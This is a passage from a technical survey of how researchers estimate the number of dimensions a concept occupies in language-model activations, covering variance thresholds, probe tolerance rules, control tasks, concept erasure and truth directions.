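### Seventy dimensions for recalled facts

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* applied a fixed-share rule to the language model Llama-3-8B. Each prompt contains 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a query. The prompts cover 34 relations from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts, with 90 queries for each relation.

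The 98 percent rule in this study applies to the cross-covariance between the activations at the query token in layer 30 and vectors for the correct answers, not to the variance of the activations alone. A direction that varies a lot but is unrelated to the answer therefore gets little weight. The researchers took the answer vectors from the model's output weights. They kept the smallest number of directions that held 98 percent of the total squared singular values, which was 73 of the 4,096 dimensions in their main patching experiment.

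To check how stable the rank was, the paper estimated the subspace from increasing numbers of examples. The rank fell from 69 to 61 and then stayed at 61 or 62. Varying the number of examples in the prompt gave ranks from 68 to 74, so the estimates together range from about 60 to 74. The paper attributes the higher initial rank of 69 to noisy directions that a small sample fails to suppress, and acknowledges that the data don't determine one true rank.

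The researchers then tested the 73 dimensions causally. They corrupted the prompts, for instance by shuffling the answers in the examples, which reduced accuracy from 66.0 to 40.0 percent. They next replaced part of the corrupted run's activation with the corresponding part from the clean run:

| Replaced part | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| All 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% | 98.1% |
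| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

A related experiment transplanted activations from one relation into a prompt for another. With the learned subspace, the answer switched to the new relation in 58.8 percent of cases, compared with 2.3 percent for a random subspace of the same rank, 3.3 percent for a subspace from an unrelated task, and 2.5 percent with no intervention. This is good evidence that the model uses information in the subspace.

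The remaining dimensions also carry some of the examples' effect. When the researchers added only that part of the effect to a run without examples, accuracy reached 39 percent using the effect of one example and 58 percent using that of 12. Adding only the part in the 73-dimensional subspace gave about 66 percent, and the full model reached 75 percent.

It is much less clear that 73 is the right rank. Stability isn't enough to show this, since a 98 percent rule would be just as stable in the constructed example, even though most of the dimensions it counted would be noise. The patching result shows that 73 dimensions are enough to recover most of the gap, but 30 might do nearly as well, and only patching at a series of different ranks could rule that out.

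Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the 98 percent rule counts dimensions beyond those of the concept. The model had to infer from examples whether to translate English words into French or Spanish. Counting labels would give this two-way choice one dimension, but the rule gave 92, probably because the cross-covariance includes every direction in which the answers differ, and a translation task has about as many answers as words. The dimensions counted for the recalled facts may also include differences between answers. Layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where the activation may already contain the answer, so patching the subspace could transfer "Paris" as well as the idea of a capital city.

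In the translation task, patching the 92 dimensions recovered 40.5 percent of the gap, about half as much as for recalled facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rule selected 45 dimensions for recalled facts, and patching them recovered 83.7 percent. The number of dimensions the rule selects is therefore a poor guide to how much of the behaviour a subspace accounts for.

### Several summaries of one spectrum

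Even when noise is negligible, two summaries of the same eigenvalues can differ severalfold. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used language models to write roughly two million short stories illustrating 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, they averaged a model's activations over 1,000 stories for each side and subtracted one average from the other. They scaled the 1,036 difference vectors to length one, stacked them in a matrix and examined its spectrum.

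For Qwen3-8B, the participation ratio was 10.3. Four components held 50 percent of the total, six held 64 percent, and it took 46 to reach 90 percent. Scherbakov and colleagues warn against reading the participation ratio as a ten-dimensional cutoff. The ratio depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues. The first component, which runs roughly from good to bad, holds 23.8 percent of the total and accounts for more than half of the sum of squares in the ratio's denominator. The number of components needed to reach 90 percent depends much more on the long tail, where each component holds less than 2.5 percent.

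Unlike the tail of the 200 differences above, this tail isn't mainly noise. When Scherbakov and colleagues computed each vector twice from separate halves of the stories, the two versions had a cosine of at least 0.994. Noise therefore makes up well under 1 percent of a vector's squared length, and a 90 percent rule reaches its threshold long before it has to include much noise. Both 10.3 and 46 are reasonable descriptions of the spectrum, since 10.3 measures how concentrated it is and 46 counts the directions needed for a fairly complete account.

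The spectrum of this matrix describes how much the 1,036 concepts overlap with each other, so neither number is the dimension of a concept. The method assigns each concept exactly one vector, so the matrix cannot show whether honesty has one dimension or twenty. To find the dimension of honesty, a researcher would need many separate contrast differences for that concept alone.

The paper also applies the participation ratio to the coordinates of single vectors, where the median is in the hundreds. This measures how many of the model's coordinates contribute to one direction. Rotating the axes would change the ratio, even though the direction would still have one dimension.

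### High variance without the concept

A more basic objection is that variance measures how much activations vary along a direction, which may have little to do with how the model uses it. Salfati (2026) tested this in *Variance Is Not Importance*, a study of how far language models can be compressed. In GPT-2, a small model with 768 dimensions, two dimensions held 90 percent of the variance after the third block of layers. Salfati projected the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their leading components and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

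| Dimensions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

A subspace with 95 percent of the variance thus leaves the model practically unable to predict text. In the larger Mistral 7B, Salfati compared the 128 directions of highest variance with the 128 directions in a middle layer that best predict the final layer. The two sets overlapped by 4 percent, while two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 3 percent if we measure overlap by the average squared cosine.

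The results don't fit very well with Salfati's suggestion that a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it. Adding small amounts of noise along each component showed that GPT-2 was about equally sensitive to all of them. If so, importance should be as concentrated as variance, and eight dimensions should have been nearly enough.

Massive activations are a more convincing explanation. These are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first token of a text. The difference between those positions and all the others dominates the variance, even though it carries little information about the text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component accounted for between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In GPT-2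 it accounted for 97 percent. Keeping the top few components would then preserve the difference between the unusual positions and the rest, but discard most of what distinguishes ordinary tokens from each other.

If one component holds 97 percent of the variance, any threshold up to 97 percent gives a rank of 1 and the participation ratio can't exceed 1.07, whatever concept the dataset was designed to study. Delisle and Tan show that a high percentage of explained variance can be misleading. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few learned directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

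The dominant component is useful to the model. Massive activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which removing the weights that produce massive activations badly damaged language models. A direction can therefore have very high variance and be essential to the model yet be unrelated to the concept under study.

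Leaving out the first token position reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7 percent. Researchers who use only the activation at the last token may avoid such a dominant first component, but they would have to check this for each model.

### What matched differences repair

Subtracting the activations of matched contrast texts removes much of this unwanted variance. A massive activation is often nearly the same whatever the text, so it cancels like any other shared feature when both texts in a pair have it at the positions the researcher uses. Variance in the differences is therefore much better evidence about a concept than variance in the raw activations.

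Scherbakov and colleagues' paired stories share a premise, characters, genre and language, but their wording still differs systematically. In the English stories about admitting or hiding an error, *sorry* appears in 39 of the 200 in which someone admits it and in none of those in which someone hides it. Across all 1,036 concepts, a classifier using only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases separated the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986. In datasets of true and false statements, negation can cause a similar problem by dominating the differences.

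Scherbakov and colleagues tested how much distinctive words affect the vectors for ten concepts. They replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as *thing* and *place*, and computed the vectors again. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, so those directions don't depend mainly on a few distinctive words. The cosine for *utilitarian push* was lower, at 0.78. The test covered only one averaged vector per concept. The smaller components of the individual differences determine whether a rank comes out as 3 or 10, and they might depend much more on vocabulary.

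Another option is to compare a concept with other concepts as well as with its opposite. Xenos and colleagues look for directions in which the target concept's activations vary a lot and those of the other concepts vary little. They subtract the other concepts' average scatter matrix from the target's and keep the leading eigenvectors of the result. In their experiment with the skewed topics, projecting onto this subspace reduced the loss in benchmark score from 46 percent to 12 percent. The cosine with the topic direction was only 0.071, and the method used no topic labels.

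This works because the texts for the other concepts also vary in topic, so topic looks like shared variation. A quirk found only in the target concept's texts, such as a habit of apologising, would remain after the subtraction and count towards the rank. The method doesn't show whether the model uses the directions that are left. The researcher also has to choose the rank. Xenos and colleagues chose it by how well the resulting vector steered the model, and they offer 32 as a default.

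## Held-out probe accuracy for parts of speech, gender and speakers

A direction with high variance may have nothing to do with the concept. Held-out probe accuracy avoids this problem because a direction counts only if it helps predict the concept's label on data not used in training.

### The tolerance rule

Hernandez and Andreas wrote their tolerance rule as a formula. If *R* is the matrix of activations, they look for the smallest *d* that satisfies

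$$S\big(g(R)\big) - S\big(g'(\Pi_d R)\big) \le \alpha$$

$\Pi_d$ projects the activations down to *d* dimensions, and *g* and *g′* are the best probes for the full and the projected activations. *S* is held-out accuracy, and α is the tolerance, set to 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

Gradient descent can't optimise *d* directly, because rank is always a whole number. They therefore trained a separate probe for every *d* from 1 to 32, and then for 64, 128 and so on. They trained each probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, together with its projection, which pulls the projection towards directions that help to predict the labels. In the days-of-the-week example, joint training would skip the direction for text length, which a researcher using principal components had to include before reaching the whole circle.

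The models were ELMo, a recurrent network with 1,024 dimensions per layer, and BERT, a transformer with 768. Both are small by current standards. The labels came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated with their grammar. One task was to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "plural noun". Another was to name the relation between two grammatically linked words, also from 45 options. The hardest was to find the word that each word depends on, as *dog* depends on *barked* in "The dog barked". Each task had a control version with arbitrary labels. The table shows how many dimensions the rule gave.

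| Activations | Part of speech | Control | Relation label | Control | Dependency edge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, word embeddings | 6 | 256 | 5 | 512 | 11 | 13 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 5 | 256 | 3 | 512 | 13 | 17 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 6 | 256 | 4 | 256 | 21 | 23 |
| BERT, word embeddings | 4 | 26 | 6 | 256 | 13 | 7 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 5 | 128 | 6 | 256 | 17 | 9 |
| BERT, layer 4 | 6 | 128 | 5 | 256 | 13 | 10 |
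| BERT, layer 8 | 7 | 256 | 5 | 64 | 13 | 12 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 10 | 256 | 6 | 24 | 20 | 11 |

The 45 part-of-speech tags take only 4 to 10 dimensions in BERT. Dependency edges take more, 11 to 21 across the two models.

These dimension counts depend on how much loss of accuracy is tolerated. Five dimensions of ELMo's first layer gave 93 percent accuracy on parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had trained a linear probe on the same layer and reached 97.0 percent with ten dimensions, against 97.2 percent with no limit on dimensions. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the count would probably have been closer to ten than to five.

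The rule also gives small numbers when there is almost nothing to find, so a dimension count means little without the probe's accuracy. In BERT's last layer, the control for relation labels needs only 24 dimensions, but the probe is only 20 percent accurate. A 5-point allowance is large relative to an accuracy that low. When Hernandez and Andreas repeated the experiment on an untrained BERT, some control tasks needed a single dimension, with accuracies around 10 percent.

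Accuracy can fall as *d* grows, as it did for literal and figurative nouns. Cho and colleagues found that the accuracy of a probe in GPT-2 for whether an answer is correct fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. When this happens, the score in the full space may be too low a standard, so a researcher should compare each subspace's score with the best score at any size.

### Control tasks

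A probe can succeed by memorising words instead of reading grammar from the activations. Hewitt and Liang measured this with a control task, in which each distinct word is given a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. If *run* is assigned the adjective tag, every occurrence of *run* counts as an adjective. Grammar does not help with this task, so the probe has to identify each word and remember its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

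On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe was 97.2 percent accurate on the real tags, and a neural network with one hidden layer was 97.3 percent accurate. On the random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2 percent and the network 92.8 percent, so the network's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags could easily come from memorisation. Limiting the linear probe to ten dimensions reduced its accuracy on the random tags to 64.0 percent but barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags.

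Random tags take many dimensions because words with the same tag have nothing else in common, so the probe must use enough dimensions to tell thousands of words apart. Real tags take fewer because they group words that the model already represents in similar ways. The difference in the table between 5 dimensions for real tags and 128 or 256 for random ones is good evidence that part of speech is compact in these models, since it shows that not every labelling of the vocabulary with 45 tags fits into a few dimensions.

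Dependency edges are an exception, because their control takes about as many dimensions as the real task in ELMo and fewer in BERT. For this control, Hewitt and Liang attached each word at random to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Hernandez and Andreas conjecture that a neural network can memorise the right behaviour for each word because there are only three possible behaviours. They cite the lower accuracy of linear probes on this control, but this is weak support because linear probes lose about as much accuracy on the real edges. Whatever the cause, comparison with this control gives no evidence that the low rank of dependency edges reflects grammatical structure.

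*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks more generally for removing the ambiguity of real language, since a word like *love* must always be a noun or always be a verb. The best solution to such a task is a lookup table that returns a word's tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a part-of-speech control dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and the high ranks of the controls in the table partly measure how widely the model spreads information about word identity.

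Another comparison uses an untrained model with the real labels, so that only the training is removed. In layer 1 of the untrained BERT, parts of speech took 14 dimensions, compared with 5 in the trained model, and the probe was less accurate. Training thus seems to make grammatical categories easier to read and more compact.

### How 45 tags fit in six dimensions

Counting labels would give part of speech 44 dimensions, one fewer than the number of labels, because of a limit on estimators that use class means. If a researcher averages the activations for each of *n* classes and subtracts the overall mean, the resulting vectors span at most *n* − 1 dimensions, just as the 275 centred persona vectors spanned 274. *Locating Language-Specific Information in Contextualized Embeddings* (Liang, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) gives this bound for linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding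 directions that separate classes.

A linear probe has the same limit. It computes a score for each of the *n* classes and predicts the class with the highest score. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the prediction, so only *n* − 1 differences between the scores matter.

The classes may need far fewer dimensions than this upper bound, because they only need to be far enough apart, not on separate axes. If $m_i$ is the mean of class *i*, a linear probe can give that class the score $m_i \cdot h - \lVert m_i\rVert^2/2$ for an activation *h*. Choosing the highest score assigns *h* to the nearest class mean. The method works for any number of distinct means in any number of dimensions, as long as the noise is small compared with the gaps between them. This is why the seven days of the week fit in a plane, and even a single line was nearly enough.

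Six dimensions have plenty of room for 45 tags, since even two positions per axis would give 64 combinations. The tags also have features in common that could serve as axes. For example, "plural noun" and "plural proper noun" share number, and several verb tags differ only in tense. Hernandez and Andreas found that, in many layers, distinguishing noun tags from each other took about half as many dimensions as distinguishing all 45 tags, and that these dimensions lay within the same subspace.

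When Hernandez and Andreas restricted the probe to a subset of neurons, however, it needed more than half of them, so six dimensions don't correspond to six neurons. They repeatedly removed the neuron whose removal did the least harm, and this search could have missed a smaller set.

For a concept with two values, the bound makes the criterion useless with a linear probe. Projecting onto the probe's weight vector loses none of the probe's accuracy, so the answer is always one dimension. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared single directions with a full 1,024-dimensional probe at telling 200 reasoning questions from 200 factual ones in Qwen3-0.6B. All reached an AUROC of 1.00. The probe's own weight vector was certain to match the full probe. The result for the difference between the class means is more informative because it could have been lower, although word frequencies alone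 reached 0.99. The same limit applies to linear probes for whether a statement is true.

The bound is also easy to mistake for a discovery. Liang and colleagues studied language identity in a multilingual version of BERT that covers 104 languages. They ranked directions by how well each separates languages, then tested the leading *x* directions, the next *x*, and a random *x*. The second group stopped doing better than the random one at about *x* = 100. From this they conclude that up to 100 dimensions contain all the information about language identity, and they note that this agrees with the theoretical bound. But the agreement is partly automatic, because their methods could hardly have placed the information in many more dimensions than there are languages. With the same ranking, the linguistic features of a language took about 70 dimensions and language families about 30.

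### The probe's task

In one dimension, a linear probe can assign each class only a single interval. If a class occupies two intervals with another class between them, a linear probe needs another dimension to separate the classes, but a non-linear probe can separate them with one. A more flexible probe can therefore give a lower dimension count for the same activations.

Hernandez and Andreas chose a non-linear probe because they wanted to find information in any form. They also trained linear probes at the ranks that the non-linear ones had selected. For part-of-speech tags, the two kinds of probe were within a point of each other in accuracy in every layer, so the choice barely matters. For dependency edges, the linear probe was 2 to 10 points worse. In ELMo's second layer, a linear probe restricted to 21 dimensions scored 8 points below an unrestricted one, so a linear probe would need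 more than 21 dimensions to satisfy the 5-point rule.

The count also depends on how much the probe has to predict. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, set a stricter task on the same kind of grammatical annotation. Each sentence's dependency edges form a tree, and the distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. Their probe learns a matrix *B* with *k* rows that makes the following squared distance as close as possible to the distance in the tree:

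$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$$

Connecting the words that the probe places closest together recovered 77 percent of syntax-tree edges with ELMo's first layer and up to 82.5 percent with the larger BERT. Linking each word to its neighbour recovered 48.9 percent. Accuracy stopped improving once *k* reached about 64 or 128 dimensions, several times the 11 to 21 for finding one word's parent.

Much of this difference may come from the geometry of distances. Suppose word *A* is linked to *B*, and *B* to *C*. The squared distance should be 1 between linked words and 2 from *A* to *C*, so by Pythagoras's theorem the two links meet at a right angle. Applying the same argument to longer paths shows that all the links in a sentence must be perpendicular to each other, so representing *n* words exactly takes *n* − 1 dimensions. A 50-word sentence, the longest that Hewitt and Manning included in their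 distance correlations, would take 49.

The probe only approximates the distances, so this isn't a strict lower limit. But it does suggest why ELMo and both sizes of BERT needed roughly the same rank, which Hewitt and Manning found curious and left unexplained. The models were probed on the same sentences, so a rank of 64 might reflect the probe's target more than how these models store grammar.

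### Retention and leakage for gender

The tolerance rule finds a subspace that is sufficient for predicting the label, but it does not test whether the rest of the space also predicts it. Naowarat and colleagues therefore measure both retention (probe accuracy inside the subspace) and leakage (probe accuracy outside it). Ideally, retention equals the probe's accuracy on the full activations, and leakage is no higher than the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

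The experiments split the data into three parts, one for estimating the subspace, one for training the probes and one for measuring accuracy. The split matters most for LEACE, a concept-erasure method which guarantees that no linear probe can do better than guessing on the data used to estimate the subspace. Testing on that same data would therefore always show perfect erasure.

One experiment used short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. BERT turned each biography into a single vector. The table gives the gender results, in percent, for subspaces from four methods.

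| Method | Retention | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Covariance with the label | 99.1 | 58.6 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 |
| Ideal value | 99.1 | 53.5 |

The four methods are equally good by the tolerance rule, because each finds a subspace that predicts gender as well as the full activations do. But a new probe still predicts gender correctly for almost every biography after the subspace found by logistic regression is removed.

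For example, suppose a representation has two coordinates that both equal +1 or −1 depending on gender, plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The best linear classifier relies almost entirely on the first coordinate. Removing the classifier's direction leaves the second coordinate nearly intact, so a new probe is still right 99.8 percent of the time. The difference between the class means, in contrast, gives both coordinates equal weight, and a probe along that direction is also almost perfect. Removing it leaves only the difference between the two coordinates, which averages zero for both genders, so a new probe is right half the time.

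Both directions in the example are one-dimensional and sufficient. They differ because the classifier relies on the least noisy evidence, while erasure must remove every average difference between the classes.

LEACE does well on both measures because its projection is oblique, meaning that it measures an activation's position along one direction and subtracts along another. With two classes, it measures along the direction that linear discriminant analysis would choose and subtracts along the difference between the means. Its retention in the table therefore matches that of discriminant analysis, and its leakage matches that of the covariance method.

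The pattern is the same for professions, which have more classes. Logistic regression retains 77.7 percent and leaks 63.8 percent, while LEACE retains 76.0 percent and leaks 30.0 percent, the same accuracy as always guessing the most common profession. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a high-retention subspace may not be unique, so researchers shouldn't draw conclusions about how a concept is organised from one such subspace alone. This caution applies to the nested noun and verb subspaces in BERT, since nobody has shown that another equally predictive subspace would have the same structure.

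Leakage can come from correlations in the text as well as from redundancy, as in the example of *walk* and *go*. Guerner and colleagues break the correlation between the concept part of an activation and the remainder by combining the concept part of one activation with the remainder of another, chosen independently. They then calculate how much each part determines about the model's next word. For verbal number in English, a one-dimensional LEACE subspace held a large share of the information by this measure. The measure uses the model's own predictions and needs no probe, but it relies on combinations of parts that may never arise from real text.

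Leakage is also common in newer language models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) built language subspaces from mathematics problems in eleven languages and tested them on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The subspace built from the language means can have at most ten dimensions. In three of the models, removing it reduced an existing probe's accuracy to between 24 and 36 percent at the layers they highlighted. A probe retrained on the remaining activations identified the language more than 99.7 percent of the time. The existing probe's drop in accuracy shows only that it depended on the removed dimensions. Measuring leakage requires a new probe, whose accuracy here shows that the subspace is far from complete.

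### Speakers outside the training sample

Naowarat and colleagues also studied HuBERT, a speech model with 768-dimensional activations. They estimated a subspace for speaker identity from recordings of 40 people and tested it on 40 others. With LEACE, a probe identified speakers with 48.9 percent accuracy from the subspace and 54.4 percent from what was left over. The ideal values were 79.9 and 2.7 percent.

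The size of the subspace was only part of the problem. When the subspace was estimated from the same 40 people who appeared in the test, retention and leakage were both close to ideal. About 40 dimensions are therefore enough to distinguish any particular 40 speakers, but another 40 speakers differ from each other in partly different directions.

They then estimated the subspace from 1,172 speakers and varied its size. The table gives a probe's accuracy, in percent, for unseen speakers and for phones (individual speech sounds).

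| Dimensions | Speaker, inside | Speaker, outside | Phone, inside | Phone, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 11.0 | 87.6 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 87.4 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 39.5 | 86.0 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 69.8 | 82.9 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 86.1 | 63.4 |
| 768 (all) | 80.0 | 2.7 | 87.8 | 7.9 |

A 5-point tolerance on retention selects 300 dimensions from this table. The same tolerance on leakage selects 500, the number that must be removed to bring a new probe within 5 points of guessing. A probe on those 500 dimensions identifies phones correctly 70 percent of the time, so the subspace is hardly specific to speakers. Removing it lowers phone accuracy on the remaining dimensions relatively little, which suggests that HuBERT encodes much of the phone information both inside and outside the subspace.

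Part-of-speech tags come from a closed list, and every tag in the test data also appears in the training data. Speakers and faces have no such list, so the test data can include people who weren't in the training data. A compact subspace fitted to a small sample of people may describe those people better than it describes the concept. A probe can reveal this only if whole classes are held out as well as individual examples.

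### Decodable information that the model may not use

Even a subspace with ideal retention and leakage might contain information that does not affect the model's behaviour. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether syntax probes predict grammatical ability. They trained three kinds of probe, including the structural probe, on 32 models and compared the probes' accuracy with the models' scores on a benchmark of sentence pairs. A model succeeds on a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

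The structural probe's accuracy explained about 5 percent of the variation between models, which was not statistically significant, and the other two probes did worse. A second analysis looked at single edges that should matter for a pair, such as the link between subject and verb. In three of four difficult sets of pairs, for most models, either the probe was right about the edge and the model wrong about the pair, or the reverse, in roughly 40 to 60 percent of cases, which is about how often two unrelated coin flips would disagree.

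This is strong evidence against using probe accuracy to rank models by their grasp of grammar, but weaker evidence that models don't use the directions their probes find. A model might use those directions and still fail for other reasons, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test this by changing activations.

Hernandez and Andreas did run a small experiment that changed activations. They found a four-dimensional subspace of BERT's last layer that distinguishes kinds of noun and a three-dimensional one that distinguishes kinds of verb. They then hid one word in sentences like "The author that the senators hurt is okay", ablated one of the subspaces at the hidden word, and had BERT predict the word.

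Ablating the noun subspace weakened BERT's preference for *author* over *authors* but hardly affected its choice of verb form. Ablating the verb subspace weakened its preference between verb forms instead, with little effect on the noun. BERT still put nouns and verbs in the right places. The total probability of a noun in the subject position fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 without the noun subspace, and the total probability of a verb in the verb position fell only from 0.54 to 0.50 without the verb subspace. Each ablation is a control for the other, so the effect isn't simply general damage to the model.

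BERT therefore uses at least some of what these probes found, if only in the last step before it predicts a word. The experiment tells us less about the number of dimensions, because it tested each subspace at only one size. BERT might depend on only two of the three verb dimensions, or on others that the probe didn't use.

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared a probe's subspace with a smaller subspace inside it. They studied two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models, using concepts such as the units digit of the answer. The class means differed by more than chance in 89 percent of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept. The resulting subspaces had a median of nine dimensions, but nine is also the most that class means can span for a digit with ten possible values.

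Kumar and colleagues then fitted shapes such as helices to the activations inside each subspace and intervened on only the directions that the shape occupied, at most five. These narrower interventions had about 61 percent of the effect on the answer that intervening on the whole subspace had. Only 46 of 1,330 combinations passed all four tests, for decodability, a clear shape, independence from related concepts and an effect on the answer. That count is low partly because a concept has to pass every test, so the models may use more than those 46. The subspaces of different concepts also overlapped heavily, so some of the effect of changing one concept may come from changing another. Researchers who want only the dimensions that a model uses can instead learn the subspace from interventions.

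## Truth of statements as one, two or three dimensions

A statement is either true or false, so a single linear probe can find only one dimension of truth. To test whether truth has more dimensions, researchers vary the statements, for instance by adding negated sentences or new subjects, and check whether the same direction still separates true from false. Their answers range from one dimension to eight, although most studied simple facts in models of similar size.

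### Negation and the second direction

Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with a second direction. They collected true and false statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and negated each one by inserting "not". They recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and approximated it as

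$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here μ is the mean activation of the statement's dataset, and each topic has one dataset of affirmative statements and another of negated ones. The label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A least-squares fit gives the general truth direction $t_G$ and the polarity-sensitive truth direction $t_P$. The four kinds of statement then sit at these positions relative to their dataset's mean:

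| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | "Paris is in France": $+t_G + t_P$ | "Paris is in Japan": $-t_G - t_P$ |
| Negated | "Paris is not in Japan": $+t_G - t_P$ | "Paris is not in France": $-t_G + t_P$ |

$t_P$ is positive for both sentences about France and negative for both about Japan, so its sign encodes whether the claim would be true without the "not".

A probe trained on affirmative statements learns roughly the direction $t_G + t_P$, but true and false negated statements differ along $t_G - t_P$. The inner product of these two vectors is $\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$. The probe therefore works on negated statements if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, is useless if they are equally long, and gives reversed answers if $t_G$ is shorter.

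To check whether two dimensions were enough, Bürger and colleagues subtracted each dataset's mean and averaged its true and false statements separately. In a balanced dataset the two averages are exact opposites, so each dataset contributes one direction. With the six affirmative datasets, the first principal component explained about 60 percent of the variance, compared with about 17 percent if the six directions had been unrelated and equal in length. After they added the negated datasets, the first two components together explained more than 60 percent, and their cosines with $t_G$ and $t_P$ were 0.87 and 0.93. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no significant third component.

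This is good evidence that the datasets share a small set of directions, because 24 datasets could have produced up to 24 directions. It can't show whether truth has several dimensions within one dataset, since the averaging leaves only one direction per dataset.

Bürger and colleagues did find more structure in a second test, in which they removed $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the training data. True and false statements about cities were still linearly separable, which they attribute to features specific to that topic. A new direction trained on affirmative and negated statements no longer generalised, but adding statements joined by "and" to the training data restored generalisation to both kinds of compound statement. This implies at least one more direction, which they considered minor because it adds little accuracy. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, one of the researchers agreed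 that $t_G$ might be a combination of other features.

### Polarity as the third direction

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) found three directions using the same four kinds of statement about cities. Their method finds directions along which the differences between versions of a statement vary more than the statements themselves. In Llama-2-7B, the first direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated them by whether the claim is true with "not" removed, which $t_P$ encodes. The third separated affirmative statements from negated ones.

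The two studies agree about the model but differ in what they count. Bürger and colleagues remove polarity before the analysis by subtracting separate means for affirmative and negated statements. Their lie detector adds it back by combining $t_G$ with a separately trained polarity direction, because the two kinds of statement need slightly different cutoffs. On replies from role-playing scenarios, the detector distinguished lies from truthful answers with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for ordinary logistic regression.

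The means of four groups can span at most three dimensions. The three directions are always perpendicular, because the method computes them as eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix. The match between each eigenvector and a single distinction is more informative, because the method would have blended the three distinctions if the model represented them at oblique angles.

The number of dimensions needed to represent truth depends on the purpose. Detecting false statements with a linear probe requires only $t_G$. Erasing truth requires removing both $t_G$ and $t_P$. If only $t_G$ is ablated, a non-linear probe could still recover the truth of every statement by multiplying τ*p* by *p* to get τ, which a linear probe can't do. Removing $t_P$ as well leaves only polarity, which is independent of truth in a balanced dataset. Describing all four combinations of truth and polarity requires all three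 dimensions.

Badly matched pairs can add a direction that has nothing to do with truth. Schouten and Bloem applied their method to COPA, a dataset in which a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and found two large eigenvalues. The direction for the first tracked whether the answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the direction for the second predicted the correct answer with 70 percent accuracy. A researcher who only counted large eigenvalues would have concluded that truth has two dimensions.

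### The balance changes with depth

Bürger and colleagues analysed one layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$, whose share was shrinking.

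These shares are consistent with the inner product above. In layers 4 to 10, where $t_P$ is longer, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, meaning it almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers it began to generalise well.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in which the model has not yet separated truth from polarity. If a researcher counted every direction with at least a fifth of the truth-related variance, the count would include, of these two directions, only $t_P$ at layer 7, both at layer 12, and eventually only $t_G$ if $t_P$ continues to decline. The first and last counts would be the same even though they refer to different directions.

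The evidence that the balance changes is strong, but it doesn't show that later layers stop using $t_P$, because Poulis and colleagues measured variance and probe accuracy, not effects on the model's output. Together, the two directions also hold only about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and two thirds at layer 12.

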